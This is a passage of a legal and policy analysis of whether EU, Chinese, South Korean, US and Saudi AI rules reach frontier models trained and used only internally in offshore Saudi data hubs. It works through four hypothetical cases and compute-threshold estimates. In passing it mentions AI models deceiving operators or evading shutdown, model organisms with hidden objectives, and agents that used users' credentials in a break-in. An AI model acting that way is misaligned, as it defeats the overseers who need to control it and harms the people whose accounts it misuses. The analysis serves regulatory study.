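Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarised an earlier version of this analysis in December. In that version, the absence of a "putting into service" trigger for models was one of three possible objections to coverage. In the May chapter, Pistillo addresses this point as part of the case for coverage, and only the two research exemptions remain as objections.

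### The exclusion in the same recital

The most serious difficulty is another sentence of Recital 97, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. It states that the model duties should "in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons.

The words "in any case" suggest that this exclusion takes priority over the rule about models built into systems. If so, a company could put an internal system into service in Paris and have no duties for the model, even though the model counts as placed on the market, because the use is purely internal. On this reading, the recital that supports Pistillo's strongest argument for coverage also removes part of that coverage.

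The exclusion also helps his case in one respect, because legislators would not have needed to exclude some internal use if internal use could never trigger the model duties. They seem to have assumed that a company could owe duties for a model it only uses itself, at least when its customers depend on that use or when it affects people's rights.

The weight of either sentence depends on the status of recitals. Pistillo cites a 1989 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a recital may help interpret a rule. He also cites a line of cases, from *Nilsson* in 1998 to *Secab* in 2026, for the principle that a recital cannot override the law's own provisions. He uses this principle against Recital 109, which could be read as giving researchers a wider exemption than Article 2(6) allows.

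The same test should apply to Recital 97. When a company sells a chatbot, customers in the Union receive a way to use its model, so treating the model as placed on the market merely explains Article 3(9). When only the company's own staff use the system, the recital has to turn own use into market placement, although Article 2(1)(a) makes own use a trigger for systems but not for models. A court could regard that as filling a gap in the article or as an attempt to rewrite it. A lawyer cannot easily rely on the sentence that brings models in and dismiss the sentence that excludes purely internal processes, since both have the same legal status. If neither can change the meaning of the articles, the model duties depend on the wide reading of market placement, which Pistillo himself finds doubtful.

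### The Commission's position

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count some internal use, but not all, as placing a model on the market. They list nine examples of market placement. Eight involve supply to others, such as a download, a cloud service or a mobile app. The ninth is a model that a company uses for internal processes that either affect people's rights in the Union or are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties".

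Under the recital, a company escapes the model duties only if its internal process is not essential to third parties and does not affect people's rights. The Commission turns this exclusion around by treating a model as placed on the market if either condition fails. That step is open to challenge, because failing to qualify for an exclusion does not necessarily mean a company has done what triggers the duties. Still, the Commission's reading gives the sentence in the recital a practical purpose.

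Pistillo cites the ninth example in support of a broad reading of market placement, but he quotes only the words about internal processes and omits the conditions, which narrow the claim the example supports. A bank that approves loans with its own general-purpose model would probably meet both conditions, while an AI company that uses a model to tidy its internal notes would meet neither.

The European Commission uses a slightly different formula in the FAQ, where it writes that internal use is market placement "at least if" it affects people's rights in the Union or is essential to what the company provides to third parties "on the Union market". "At least" leaves room for other internal uses to count. But "on the Union market" makes the third-party condition narrower than in the guidelines, where the third parties could arguably be anywhere. A developer that serves only customers in its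 home country might therefore meet the condition in the guidelines but not the one in the FAQ.

Neither text binds companies. The European Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and that each case needs its own assessment. But the Commission intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer with EU operations would be unwise to ignore the ninth example.

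The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the model rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, but they give little indication of how it would treat an unreleased model. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes safety questions about security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models once they are on the market.

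Herbosch and Bastians (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI informed the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. They consider the incident reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI also sold one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a reporting duty is easier to establish for that model than for the internal-only research model. If the research model had been the only one involved, a regulator would have had to rely on the contested arguments about internal use.

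The break-in also shows a weakness in the condition about people's rights. Because the agents used individual users' credentials, the incident could have affected the rights of people in the Union. But the condition appears to have been written for processes that routinely affect people, such as sorting job applications. If an accident could satisfy it, the company would not discover that it owed safety duties until after the accident.

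### Scientific research and work before deployment

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service specifically for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. AI companies could try to claim this exemption for models they use only for AI research. Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow. On his reading, the company must both build and deploy the model for scientific research alone, so a model that also drafts contracts would not qualify. Under Recital 25, other systems remain subject to the Act even if someone uses them for research.

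Recital 25 also mentions "product-oriented" research separately, but the Act defines neither kind. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which draws a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance per year. Research connected with developing a product or improving a substance belongs to another category and can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. He takes two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose.

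If applied to AI, the tests would exempt some safety research. For example, researchers train "model organisms" to have a flaw, such as a hidden objective, in order to study it. They also build small models whose internal calculations are easier to understand. OpenAI trained one with an architecture similar to GPT-2's, which was long outdated by then. Work on using chips more efficiently, or on training methods that fix weaknesses in current products, would count as product-oriented. So would most efforts to make the next commercial model more capable.

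The comparison with chemicals is useful but not decisive. AI has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit, and Pistillo points out that scientific research can be vast in scale, as with the Large Hadron Collider. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, suggests a much broader reading, since its Recital 159 extends scientific research to technological development, applied research and privately funded research. If the AI Act used that meaning, an AI company could call most of its internal work scientific, and the Act's separate treatment of product-oriented research would have little effect. That is a good reason to prefer the narrower reading.

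Purpose is also hard to establish when a company does basic and commercial research together. Pistillo gives the example of a system that invents and tests a new way for models to learn. The work may have been scientific when it began, but the company later adopts the method for its products. It is also unclear whether a general-purpose model qualifies if the company has built a special research system around it. Pistillo thinks it could be enough for either the system or the model to be made specifically for science, because Article 2(6) refers to "systems or AI models".

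Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". It covers work on a model, whereas Article 2(6) covers models that researchers use as tools. If internal deployment counts as putting a system into service, the exemption ends when staff start using the system for its intended purpose. If it doesn't, the exemption could last for the model's whole life. Article 2(8) therefore cannot settle whether internal use triggers the Act, because when the exemption ends depends on the answer.

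It is also unclear how much development work Article 2(8) exempts. This work includes planning, pre-training and post-training, and Pistillo thinks the exemption could cover all of these or only some. When staff try early versions during training, it may be hard to tell when testing becomes use.

### Case A: the stored model

In Case A the company trains its model in the offshore zone, stores it and never uses it. Nobody supplies or uses a system, and no output reaches anyone, so none of the four routes applies. Recital 97 does not change this, because the company has not put the model into a system that anybody uses. Article 2(8) also appears to exempt the training itself from the Act.

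The result is the same for the Californian company and the host-state company. A regulator might try to rely on the Act's duties linked to training compute, but it would still have to explain why a company that has placed nothing on the Union market counts as the model's provider.

### Case B: a model that builds its successor inside the zone

In Case B, staff use the model only inside the zone, and only to build the next model. The own-use argument fails because it requires use "in the Union", and the company uses the model elsewhere. The broad reading of market placement also fails because the company has made nothing available on the Union market. The Recital 97 argument fails too, because it depends on a system being placed on the market or put into service, which the European Commission interprets in its guidelines as on the Union market or in the Union.

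The deployer route in Article 2(1)(b) instead depends on where the deployer is. A French company that used its system only in a Saudi hub would still be a deployer established in the Union. The host-state company has no presence in the Union, so this route does not cover it. The Californian company's position is less clear. If it operates in Dublin through a branch, which is legally part of the company, a regulator could argue that the company is also located in the Union. If it has a separate Irish subsidiary, the subsidiary is not the one using the system. This route leads only to system duties, which would be slight for an agent that just builds models.

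The output route depends on where the results are used. If the code, data and successor all stay in the zone, no one in the Union uses any output. If the company sends research results to engineers in Paris, Article 2(1)(c) probably applies to the system. The case is harder if the company sells the successor in the Union, because code written by the older model may be part of the product. But the definition of output seems to refer to what a system produces for somebody to use or act on, and treating an entire later model as the older one's output would stretch that definition considerably.

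The Commission's condition about essential processes could then matter more than the output route. A company that relied on the older model to write most of its successor's training code could hardly call that work inessential to the new product. If the company sells the successor to Europeans, the older model may meet the wording in the Commission's FAQ, which requires the third parties to be on the Union market but does not specify where the internal process must take place. This is the only argument in Case B that could lead to model duties.

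A developer would have two good replies. First, market placement under Article 3(9) requires somebody to make the model available on the Union market, and nobody in the Union can use the older model. Second, the developer could rely on Article 3(63), because it uses the model for development and has never placed it on the market. The scientific exemption in Article 2(6) would help less because, on Pistillo's reading, building a commercial successor is product-oriented. As long as the successor also remains private, the developer needs none of these defences, because the Act has no convincing link to the older model.

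### Case C: staff in the EU, servers abroad

In Case C, staff in an EU office use the model while the weights stay in the zone. Pistillo's own-use route fits these facts well, because the developer has given its employees a system for their work and they use it in the Union. The deployer and output routes also apply. Storing the weights in Riyadh doesn't change this, because none of these provisions depends on where the servers are.

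The system is therefore probably within the Act for both developers. Recital 97 would then treat the model as placed on the market, unless its use is purely internal, is not essential to providing a product or service to third parties, and does not affect the rights of natural persons. The outcome depends on how staff use the model. Assessing job applicants affects the rights of natural persons in the Union, and may also bring the system under the Act's stricter rules on employment. Operating a service that the Californian company sells in Europe may be essential to providing that service to third parties. Summarising internal meetings would probably not affect those rights or be essential to such a service, so the exclusion would probably apply.

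The difference between the Commission's two formulas matters for the host-state company, which sells nothing in the EU but might use the model in its European office to run a service for customers at home. Under the guidelines, that could be a process essential to third parties, but it would not meet the FAQ's condition because those customers are not on the Union market. The Commission could still rely on the words "at least", or on effects on the office's own employees.

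The legal form of the office also matters. Suppose the European staff work for a subsidiary that builds the parent's model into its own system. The European Commission's guidelines cover a similar case, in which one company first provides a model to another outside the Union, and the second builds it into a system that it puts into service in the Union. Under the guidelines, the model should count as placed on the Union market at that point. The original developer is then the provider, unless it has clearly excluded distribution and use in the Union, in which case the second company is. The guidelines do not specifically address companies in the same group, but a regulator could use this reasoning to argue that supply between them is more than the use of an "own model". The subsidiary might reply that the model has never left the group.

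### Case D: selling a smaller model

The developer in Case D trains a smaller model on the larger one's outputs and sells the smaller model in the EU. The smaller model is therefore on the Union market, and if it is general-purpose, its provider must meet the ordinary obligations for such models. Whether the sale also brings the larger model under the Act depends first on whether the two count as one model.

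The Commission defines a model broadly. It treats all of a provider's later development from the same large pre-training run as part of the same model, and its guidelines mention distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. If a developer makes a smaller model by compressing a larger one's weights, the two share a pre-training run. The Commission could then treat them as versions of one model, in which case selling the smaller version would place that model on the market.

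The argument is weaker if the smaller model starts with its own large pre-training run and only learns from text that the larger one generated, because the two models then have different origins. Under the European Commission's FAQ, a provider counting compute must include the operations it uses to generate training data that is not publicly available, but it can leave out those used to train the "parent model" that generated the data. This advice makes most sense if the parent is a separate model. Companies could therefore choose a distillation method partly for its legal consequences.

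Article 2(1)(c), which covers AI systems whose output is used in the EU, might also apply, since the smaller model's training data came from the larger one. But European customers use the smaller model's answers and never see that data. Even if a court accepted that they indirectly use the larger system's output, the article would trigger only the duties that apply to AI systems.

The best argument for including the larger model is again the Commission's condition about essential processes. The developer uses the larger model internally to produce training data for a product that it sells to third parties on the Union market. If the product's abilities come from that data, it is hard to call the process inessential. This case fits the FAQ's wording better than Case B does, because the facts include a sale in the EU and the product sold depends directly on the larger model. The argument applies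 equally to the Californian and the host-state company, since both sell the smaller model in the EU.

The developer could respond that customers received only the smaller model, and that under Article 3(9) the larger one is placed on the market only if it is itself made available on the Union market. This defence is strong on a strict reading of the article, and the Commission's guidelines cannot override the Act's text. The Court of Justice would have to decide whether making a product with a model can amount to supplying the model.

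## Other laws keyed to release, and the law that applies inside the zone

European lawyers can argue over whether the EU AI Act covers internal use because it mentions a provider's own use. China's main rules on generative AI leave almost no room for that argument because they apply only to services for the public. South Korea's statute and a bill in the US Congress cover earlier stages, but each has a condition that an unreleased model abroad may not meet. Any of these countries could in principle sign a treaty with Saudi Arabia and become a guest country, so what triggers their laws also matters inside an offshore zone.

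### China's public-service trigger

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Article 2 applies them to the use of generative AI to provide text, images and other content "to the public within the territory of the People's Republic of China" (Han Kun, 2023). It excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Han Kun, a law firm, reads this as an exclusion for research and internal applications.

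The Measures therefore do not cover an unreleased model, whether the company trains it in Shanghai or Riyadh. Unlike the EU's exemption for work "prior to" market entry, the Chinese exclusion depends on whether the company currently offers a public service, not on its plans. A company could sell its model abroad without triggering the Measures, as long as it offered nothing to the public in mainland China.

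Some of the duties do concern training. Article 7, for example, requires lawful sources for training data, but only service providers owe that duty. It applies to a company that opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, even if the training run ended months earlier, but never to a company that keeps its model private.

In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee added more detailed safety requirements. One clause covers assessing the supply chain of the hardware and software that Chinese models depend on, which might matter to a company that rents chips in the Gulf. But these requirements, too, are for services, as the title of CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), indicates.

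A private model is still subject to some Chinese law. Article 1, in the unofficial translation in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, bases the Measures on older statutes, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. These statutes do not depend on a model's release, but they regulate networks and data, so a company could comply with all of them without checking whether its model is dangerous. China's AI rules are still changing, and a new duty that began at development would change this result.

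### South Korea's effects test

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a safety duty for "high-performance" AI that is triggered by the amount of training compute. The law firm Cooley's summary, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), gives the threshold as 10^26 operations. Operators of such systems may have to draw up a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life cycle and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

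Under the draft enforcement decree, a system that passes the compute threshold must also meet criteria that the minister sets, taking into account the state of the technology and the degree of risk, according to Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported in January that only a very limited set of models would qualify. The models in Cases A to D all pass the compute threshold, but the ministry's criteria could still exclude some of them.

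The Act applies to conduct outside South Korea only if it affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A model that sits in storage in Riyadh affects neither. An internal model with no Korean users might affect the market indirectly, for instance by writing the code for a product the company later sells in Seoul. It is unclear how direct the effect has to be. If any later product were enough, the Act would cover much of the world's AI research, which seems further than a test based on markets and users was meant to reach.

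There is also some doubt about who owes the duty. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim distinguishes companies that "develop and deploy" AI systems from those that use such systems in their own products and services. If "deploy" means supplying the system to others, a company that only uses its model internally may not owe the duty, even if it trains the model in Korea. But this wording is the law firm's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of what the law requires.

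The Act has no counterpart to the EU's research exemptions. It exempts neither scientific research nor pre-market testing, as the Brussels think tank ECIPE points out in *Korea's new AI law*. A company training a model in Korea therefore could not avoid the safety duty by calling the work research. If it trained the model abroad, it could argue that the run has no effect in Korea, although a regulator might reply that the engineers directing the run from Seoul are acting in Korea. Moving the run offshore thus gives a developer an extra defence under Korean law, but it makes no difference under the Chinese Measures, which do not cover unreleased models.

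Even where the Act applies, its fines are small. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* puts the maximum at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, for breaches such as ignoring a ministerial order to stop or correct a violation.

### The US bill: a duty to take part and a ban on deployment

Two provisions of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would treat an internal model differently from each other. In Case B, the Californian company's staff use a model inside the zone to build the next one. Leaving aside for now that the zone is abroad, the bill would apply to the company as follows.

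1. The model is an "advanced artificial intelligence system", because the company trained it with more than 10^26 operations (section 3(1)).
2. The company is a covered developer if it designs, produces or owns such a system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Taking steps to start a training run also counts (section 3(7)). Release plays no part in this definition.
3. Every covered developer must take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. It must also hand over code, training data and weights if the department requests them (section 4(a)).
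4. Nobody may "deploy" an advanced system without complying with section 4(a). To deploy means to release, sell or otherwise provide access to the system "outside the custody of the developer" (sections 3(8) and 4(b)). The company has done none of these things, so the ban does not apply.

Section 4(c) of the bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for breaching either provision, so a company could owe it for refusing to take part, even if it never released anything. The text therefore does not support Kwon and Casper's conclusion that the bill has no enforcement mechanism for systems that a company uses only internally. Their argument about detection is sounder. They point out that a company could break the participation rule for years without the department knowing there was anything to request.

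The bill is less precise about when participation has to begin. It defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, but it makes a company a covered developer as soon as it takes steps to start the training run, when no such system exists yet. The better reading is that participation has to begin at that point, because the reference to starting a run would have little purpose unless planned compute counted. However, a developer could argue that it has no obligations until the run passes the threshold.

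Participation would also have limited effect. The department would test systems for behaviour such as deceiving their operators or evading shutdown, report the results to the company and develop "recommended containment protocols". The bill would not require a developer to follow those protocols before using a model internally.

The bill also may not reach every offshore training run. It takes its definition of interstate or foreign commerce from federal firearms law, which includes commerce between a place in a US state and a place outside it. If engineers in San Francisco send code to Riyadh and get a trained model back, a regulator could plausibly call that foreign commerce. The host-state company has no such link unless it deals with somebody in the United States.

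American courts also presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless Congress clearly provides for it. In a 1991 case about an American who worked for an oil company in Saudi Arabia, the Supreme Court held that broad statutory language about commerce was not clear enough. The bill refers to foreign commerce but does not mention training abroad. The government's best reply would be that the Californian company took its "steps to initiate a training run" in California.

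Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate commerce committee the same day. The bill tracker wtfvote.us showed no further action as of June 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its current term ends in January 2027.

### Saudi rules on training and internal use

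A developer using an ordinary Saudi data centre, outside any hub, would have few legal duties concerning the model itself. The most relevant binding rules cover data and security. CMS consider the Personal Data Protection Law directly relevant to training because it restricts how companies collect, process and transfer personal data. The law applies whether or not the model is released, so a developer could break it by training on people's private messages. The National Cybersecurity Authority's controls cover the environments in which regulated entities build and run AI. As CMS describe them, neither set of rules requires a developer to find out what its model can do.

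The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) issued guidance that addresses training, the National AI Risk Management Framework, in 2026. Mondaq's *What Saudi Arabia's AI Risk Management Framework Means For Organisations* dates it to April, but Elshaeri (2026), in *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework*, reported its introduction only in late September. According to Mondaq, the framework covers large language models, and under it developers should build risk management into how they design, train and test models. But it is a governance tool with no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models. Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* also describes it as a national reference to guide government and private entities. In July, CST, the regulator behind the hub draft, published an Arabic guide to AI adoption for technology companies (2026)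 and explicitly called it non-binding.

SDAIA's draft Responsible AI Policy, which was open for consultation from 3 April to 3 May 2026, could go further. It would apply to anyone who develops, uses or publishes AI applications or solutions in Saudi Arabia, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026). Private companies that develop, operate or deploy AI services and products would have to register with SDAIA and renew their certificates every year. Compliance would become mandatory first for large companies and those in high-risk sectors. Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026) adds that the draft sorts systems into four risk levels and provides for audits of high-risk ones.

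If SDAIA adopted this draft and could enforce it, Saudi Arabia would have a duty that starts at development, which the Chinese Measures lack. A model used only by its developer might still escape registration, since it is arguably neither a service nor a product. Access Partnership, a consultancy, cautions that the consultation does not amount to an AI-specific law. In September the OECD's policy database gained an entry for a *Responsible AI Policy* (OECD, 2026), apparently the Saudi one, but the entry describes the policy's aims without making clear whether the policy is final. On present evidence, Saudi Arabia has binding rules on the data and security of a training run, but only advice and a draft on the resulting model.

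### When the host state yields

If a guest country's law takes precedence over Saudi law inside a hub but imposes duties only at release, neither country's law covers the training run. Suppose China were the guest country and a Chinese company trained a private model in the hub. Chinese law would take precedence over Saudi rules, but the Interim Measures would not apply because the company offers no public service. The company would have no duty to assess the model and would be complying fully with the law of the zone.

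Saudi Arabia would give up little by this now, because it has no binding rule on model safety. It would give up more if the Responsible AI Policy became mandatory. A company training models in an ordinary data centre in Riyadh might then have to register, while a company in a hub in the same city might not.

Yielding can also add duties. A Saudi developer that moves into a hub could come under a guest law that requires risk assessments for internal use, although it had no such duty before. This depends partly on whether the treaty adapts the guest law's references to place, for instance by applying the law as if the zone were part of the guest country.

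Such a clause would change several of the results. Under Korean law, training in the zone would count as conduct in Korea, so a regulator would no longer need to show an effect on the Korean market. If the US bill became law, the clause would remove most of the doubt about whether the bill applies abroad. Staff using an internal system in a German hub would arguably be using it "in the Union", which would trigger the EU's rules for systems in Case B, although Germany probably could not extend the Union's territory by its own treaty. The Chinese result would stay the same, because the company offers no service to the public in the zone either.

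The United States would also be an awkward guest country because it would sign the treaty as a nation, while the American statutes that expressly mention internal use are state laws in California and New York. If "the laws of the guest country" meant only federal law, they would currently impose no equivalent duty in an American hub. The Californian company would still have to obey California's law because of its own links to the state, but the host-state company would not.

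### Private, Extended and Virtual Hubs

Whether guest law governs a training run is least certain in the Extended Hub, the natural choice for a private developer. According to Clyde & Co's summary, guest law governs the operator's "services", but a company that trains its own model on its own machines may not be providing a service to anyone. On a narrow reading, Saudi law would continue to govern the run. Pinsent Masons describe guest law as covering both data and services, which fits training better because a run consists largely of processing data. The guest government's guarantee that the operator obeys the relevant laws adds nothing if those laws contain no duty for unreleased models.

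In a Private Hub, guest law governs everything, and the user is a foreign government. This removes the doubt about services, but exemptions for the state may apply. The Korean Act, for example, excludes AI developed or used solely for national defence or security, as NYCU note, and the EU AI Act has a similar exemption. A military model in a Private Hub could therefore fall outside both Saudi law, because of the treaty, and the guest country's AI statute, because of the model's purpose.

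The Virtual Hub has a narrower rule, under which foreign law governs "customer content". Pinsent Masons say this includes software and data, so a model's weights would presumably qualify. According to Bird & Bird's *KSA*, the foreign state's courts and authorities could order somebody to produce or preserve that content. But a rule about which law governs stored files does not clearly impose a duty to test a model before using it, because that duty concerns the developer's conduct.

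The law firms' summaries mention no rule for subjects that Saudi law covers but guest law does not. In a Private Hub, "governed entirely" suggests that Saudi law would not apply to those subjects. The position in an Extended Hub is less clear, but a treaty could settle it with one sentence keeping Saudi safety rules in force wherever the guest country has none. CMS notes that the draft does not specify which authority would administer the hub law. If the Council of Ministers chose SDAIA, that body would both supervise the hubs and write the kingdom's AI policy, which would give it a reason to ask for such a provision.

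### The four cases

The table applies each law to the larger model, taking references to territory literally. It includes the US bill as if Congress had passed it.

| | A: stored | B: builds its successor in the zone | C: used by EU staff | D: used to train a smaller model sold in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | No | No | No | No |
| South Korea's safety duty | No | Only if the successor affects the Korean market, and even then doubtful | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless the smaller model reaches Korea |
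| US bill: participation | Doubtful | Arguable for the Californian company | Arguable for the Californian company | Arguable for the Californian company |
| US bill: ban on deployment | No | No | No, unless a separate company has access | No |
| Saudi data protection law, outside a hub | If training uses personal data | If training uses personal data | If training uses personal data | If training uses personal data |

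The participation duty may not apply to Case A, because the bill covers systems developed "for use" in commerce and the company never uses this one. But few companies would pay for such a training run without some use in mind, so a regulator could rely on what the company intended when it started the run.

In Case C, the ban could apply if the European staff work for a subsidiary, because giving a separate company access might count as providing it "outside the custody of the developer". The developer would argue that the weights never left its servers, but the definition also covers providing access, as when customers use a commercial chatbot without receiving its weights.

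The ban has some indirect effect in Case D. Selling the smaller model does not deploy the larger one. But if the company also used more than 10^26 operations to train the smaller model, that model is itself an advanced system, and the company may not deploy it unless "that person is in compliance with subsection (a)". This condition applies to the company as a whole, so a Californian developer that refused to hand over material on its private model could lose the right to sell the smaller one, assuming the sale counts as foreign commerce. A company with no advanced model to sell would face only the daily fine.

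## Duties triggered by training compute

Training a model on the scale of Cases A to D occupies a great many chips for weeks, even if nobody outside the company ever uses the model. A duty triggered when a training run passes a set number of operations would therefore apply whether or not the developer released the model. The United States had such a duty for about a year, until January 2025. The EU has a similar duty, but it probably binds only developers that plan to put the model on the Union market.

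### How to estimate training compute

The usual estimate needs only two numbers:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up a model's weights, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. To predict the next token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training procedure then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. With 6 × 10^11 parameters and 3 × 10^13 tokens, the estimate is:

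C = 6 × (6 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 operations

The developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The European Commission accepts either method. One of its examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that peak, a chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 100,000 of them would finish the run in Cases A to D in about 31 days.

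Neither method is exact. The Commission asks for an estimate that is accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30%. For this run, that gives a range of about 7.6 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The whole range is far above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but a developer facing a threshold of 10^26 could not be sure whether the run had exceeded it.

The formula also assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should count only those. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations with the smaller parameter count and 6 × 10^25 with the larger. The first result is below the EU threshold and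 the second is well above it, so a statute that relies on compute needs a rule for which parameters to count.

### What the threshold is for

Laws use compute thresholds for different purposes. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", and its provider then has extra duties for systemic risk. The European Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Neither figure extends the Act to a model it would otherwise leave out.

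Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, trace the AI Act's use of training compute to its drafting history. The original draft regulated AI systems according to their use. When ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, legislators added a parallel set of rules for models and used compute to decide which models those rules covered.

A compute threshold can define which companies a statute covers, as the 10^26 figure does in California's SB 53. It can also start a duty when a training run crosses it, or when a company plans a run that will. Only a threshold that starts a duty makes that duty fully compute-based, because no other event has to happen first.

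### The EU's two-week notification

Article 52 of the AI Act comes closest to such a duty. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations is met "or it becomes known that it will be met". The July 2026 amendments appear to have left this wording, the threshold and the systemic-risk duties in Article 55 unchanged, judging by *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

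Because of the words "will be met", the duty can arise as early as the planning stage. Recital 112 explains that training takes considerable planning, including the advance allocation of computing resources, so providers can know before training is complete whether a model will cross the threshold. The European Commission infers that a provider should estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the two-week notification period begins. Otherwise, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use throughout the model's life.

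The notification must give the training compute estimate to two significant figures and describe the estimation method. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Planned safety measures do not support that argument, because the Commission treats them as ways to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model as presenting systemic risk on its own initiative and, since 2 August 2026, can also impose a fine.

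A foreign company may have to notify the Commission before it is required to have a representative in the EU. Article 54 requires providers from outside the Union to appoint one before they place the model on the market.

### A developer with no plan to sell

Article 52 requires notification from "the relevant provider", a term better read here as including a company that intends to market the model. The Act defines the provider of a general-purpose model as someone who develops it and places it on the market. Taken literally, that definition would exclude a company whose model was still in training, so advance notification would never be due and the words "will be met" would be almost pointless.

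The European Commission seems to share this view. When it explained who had to notify as the rules took effect in August 2025, it referred to providers that had trained, were training or were planning to train a model "with a view to placing the model on the market".

On that reasoning, a developer that never intends to market its model owes no notification. The extra duties that follow notification all fall on providers, and it would be odd for Article 52 to use "provider" more broadly than the rest of the chapter does. A regulator could object that Article 52 doesn't mention intention and that its purpose is early warning, which is just as useful for a private model. The objection is stronger if internal use can itself count as placing a model on the market, which the Act leaves unsettled, because a company planning such use would then be planning market entry.

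Companies also change their plans. If a company intends to sell its model in the EU but shelves it after training, it should already have notified the Commission. If it trains a model for its own use and decides two years later to sell it in the EU, it would be notifying the Commission long after training, when it was supposed to do so beforehand. Some companies will not know what they intend, or will describe it inconsistently, as OpenAI did with its research model.

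Article 52 also lets the Commission designate a model that presents systemic risks if it learns of one "of which it has not been notified". That sentence does not mention the developer's plans for the model. But designation only classifies the model, and the resulting duties would apply only if the model had a provider. The Commission would also have to know that the model existed.

### How EU duties reach back into development

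Once the Act applies to a model, the provider's duties cover much of the period before release. The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run. Article 55 requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the model's development as well as from its marketing and use. The provider must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. If the model is in an offshore data centre, such as one in Riyadh, the provider would be responsible for the centre's security even if another company ran it.

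The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) gives the details, and companies may sign it to show that they comply. Measure 1.1 requires each signatory to write a safety framework that takes into account the models it is "developing, making available on the market, and/or using". Under Measure 1.2, signatories run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life and explain in the framework how they chose them. Trigger points can be based on training compute, so a developer might test its model every time the total doubles. Signatories must carry out the full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market.

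Under Commitment 4 of the Code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories also commit to deciding whether to continue developing, marketing or using a model based on whether its risk is acceptable, and Measure 4.2 sets out how they should do this. A signatory could therefore have to halt a training run before it produces anything to sell.

The timetable is slow compared with a training run. A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and then has five business days to give the AI Office access to it. If a new developer estimated its compute on the day pre-training began and used all the time allowed, the AI Office would receive the framework about seven weeks later, after the 31-day run in the example had ended. Established developers would normally have a framework in place already. The Code also sets a deadline of two weeks before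 market placement, but that deadline never arrives for a private model.

These duties apply only to models within the Act. A private model in an offshore zone will usually be outside it, in which case neither Article 55 nor the Code imposes any duties for that model. A company that has signed the Code because of other models it sells is a partial exception. In its framework, it must take account of the models it develops and uses, and estimate when it will have one that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached. It would be hard to leave a more capable internal model out of that estimate. Pistillo adds that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research, which is the use in Case B, among the sources of systemic risk.

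This would still give the AI Office only general information. Kwon and Casper note that companies owe detailed reports on a particular model only when they place it on the market, so the framework remains the main document for internal systems. They also point out that providers decide which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment. A company can also avoid these commitments by declining to sign, as Meta did in 2025.

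### The American reporting duty

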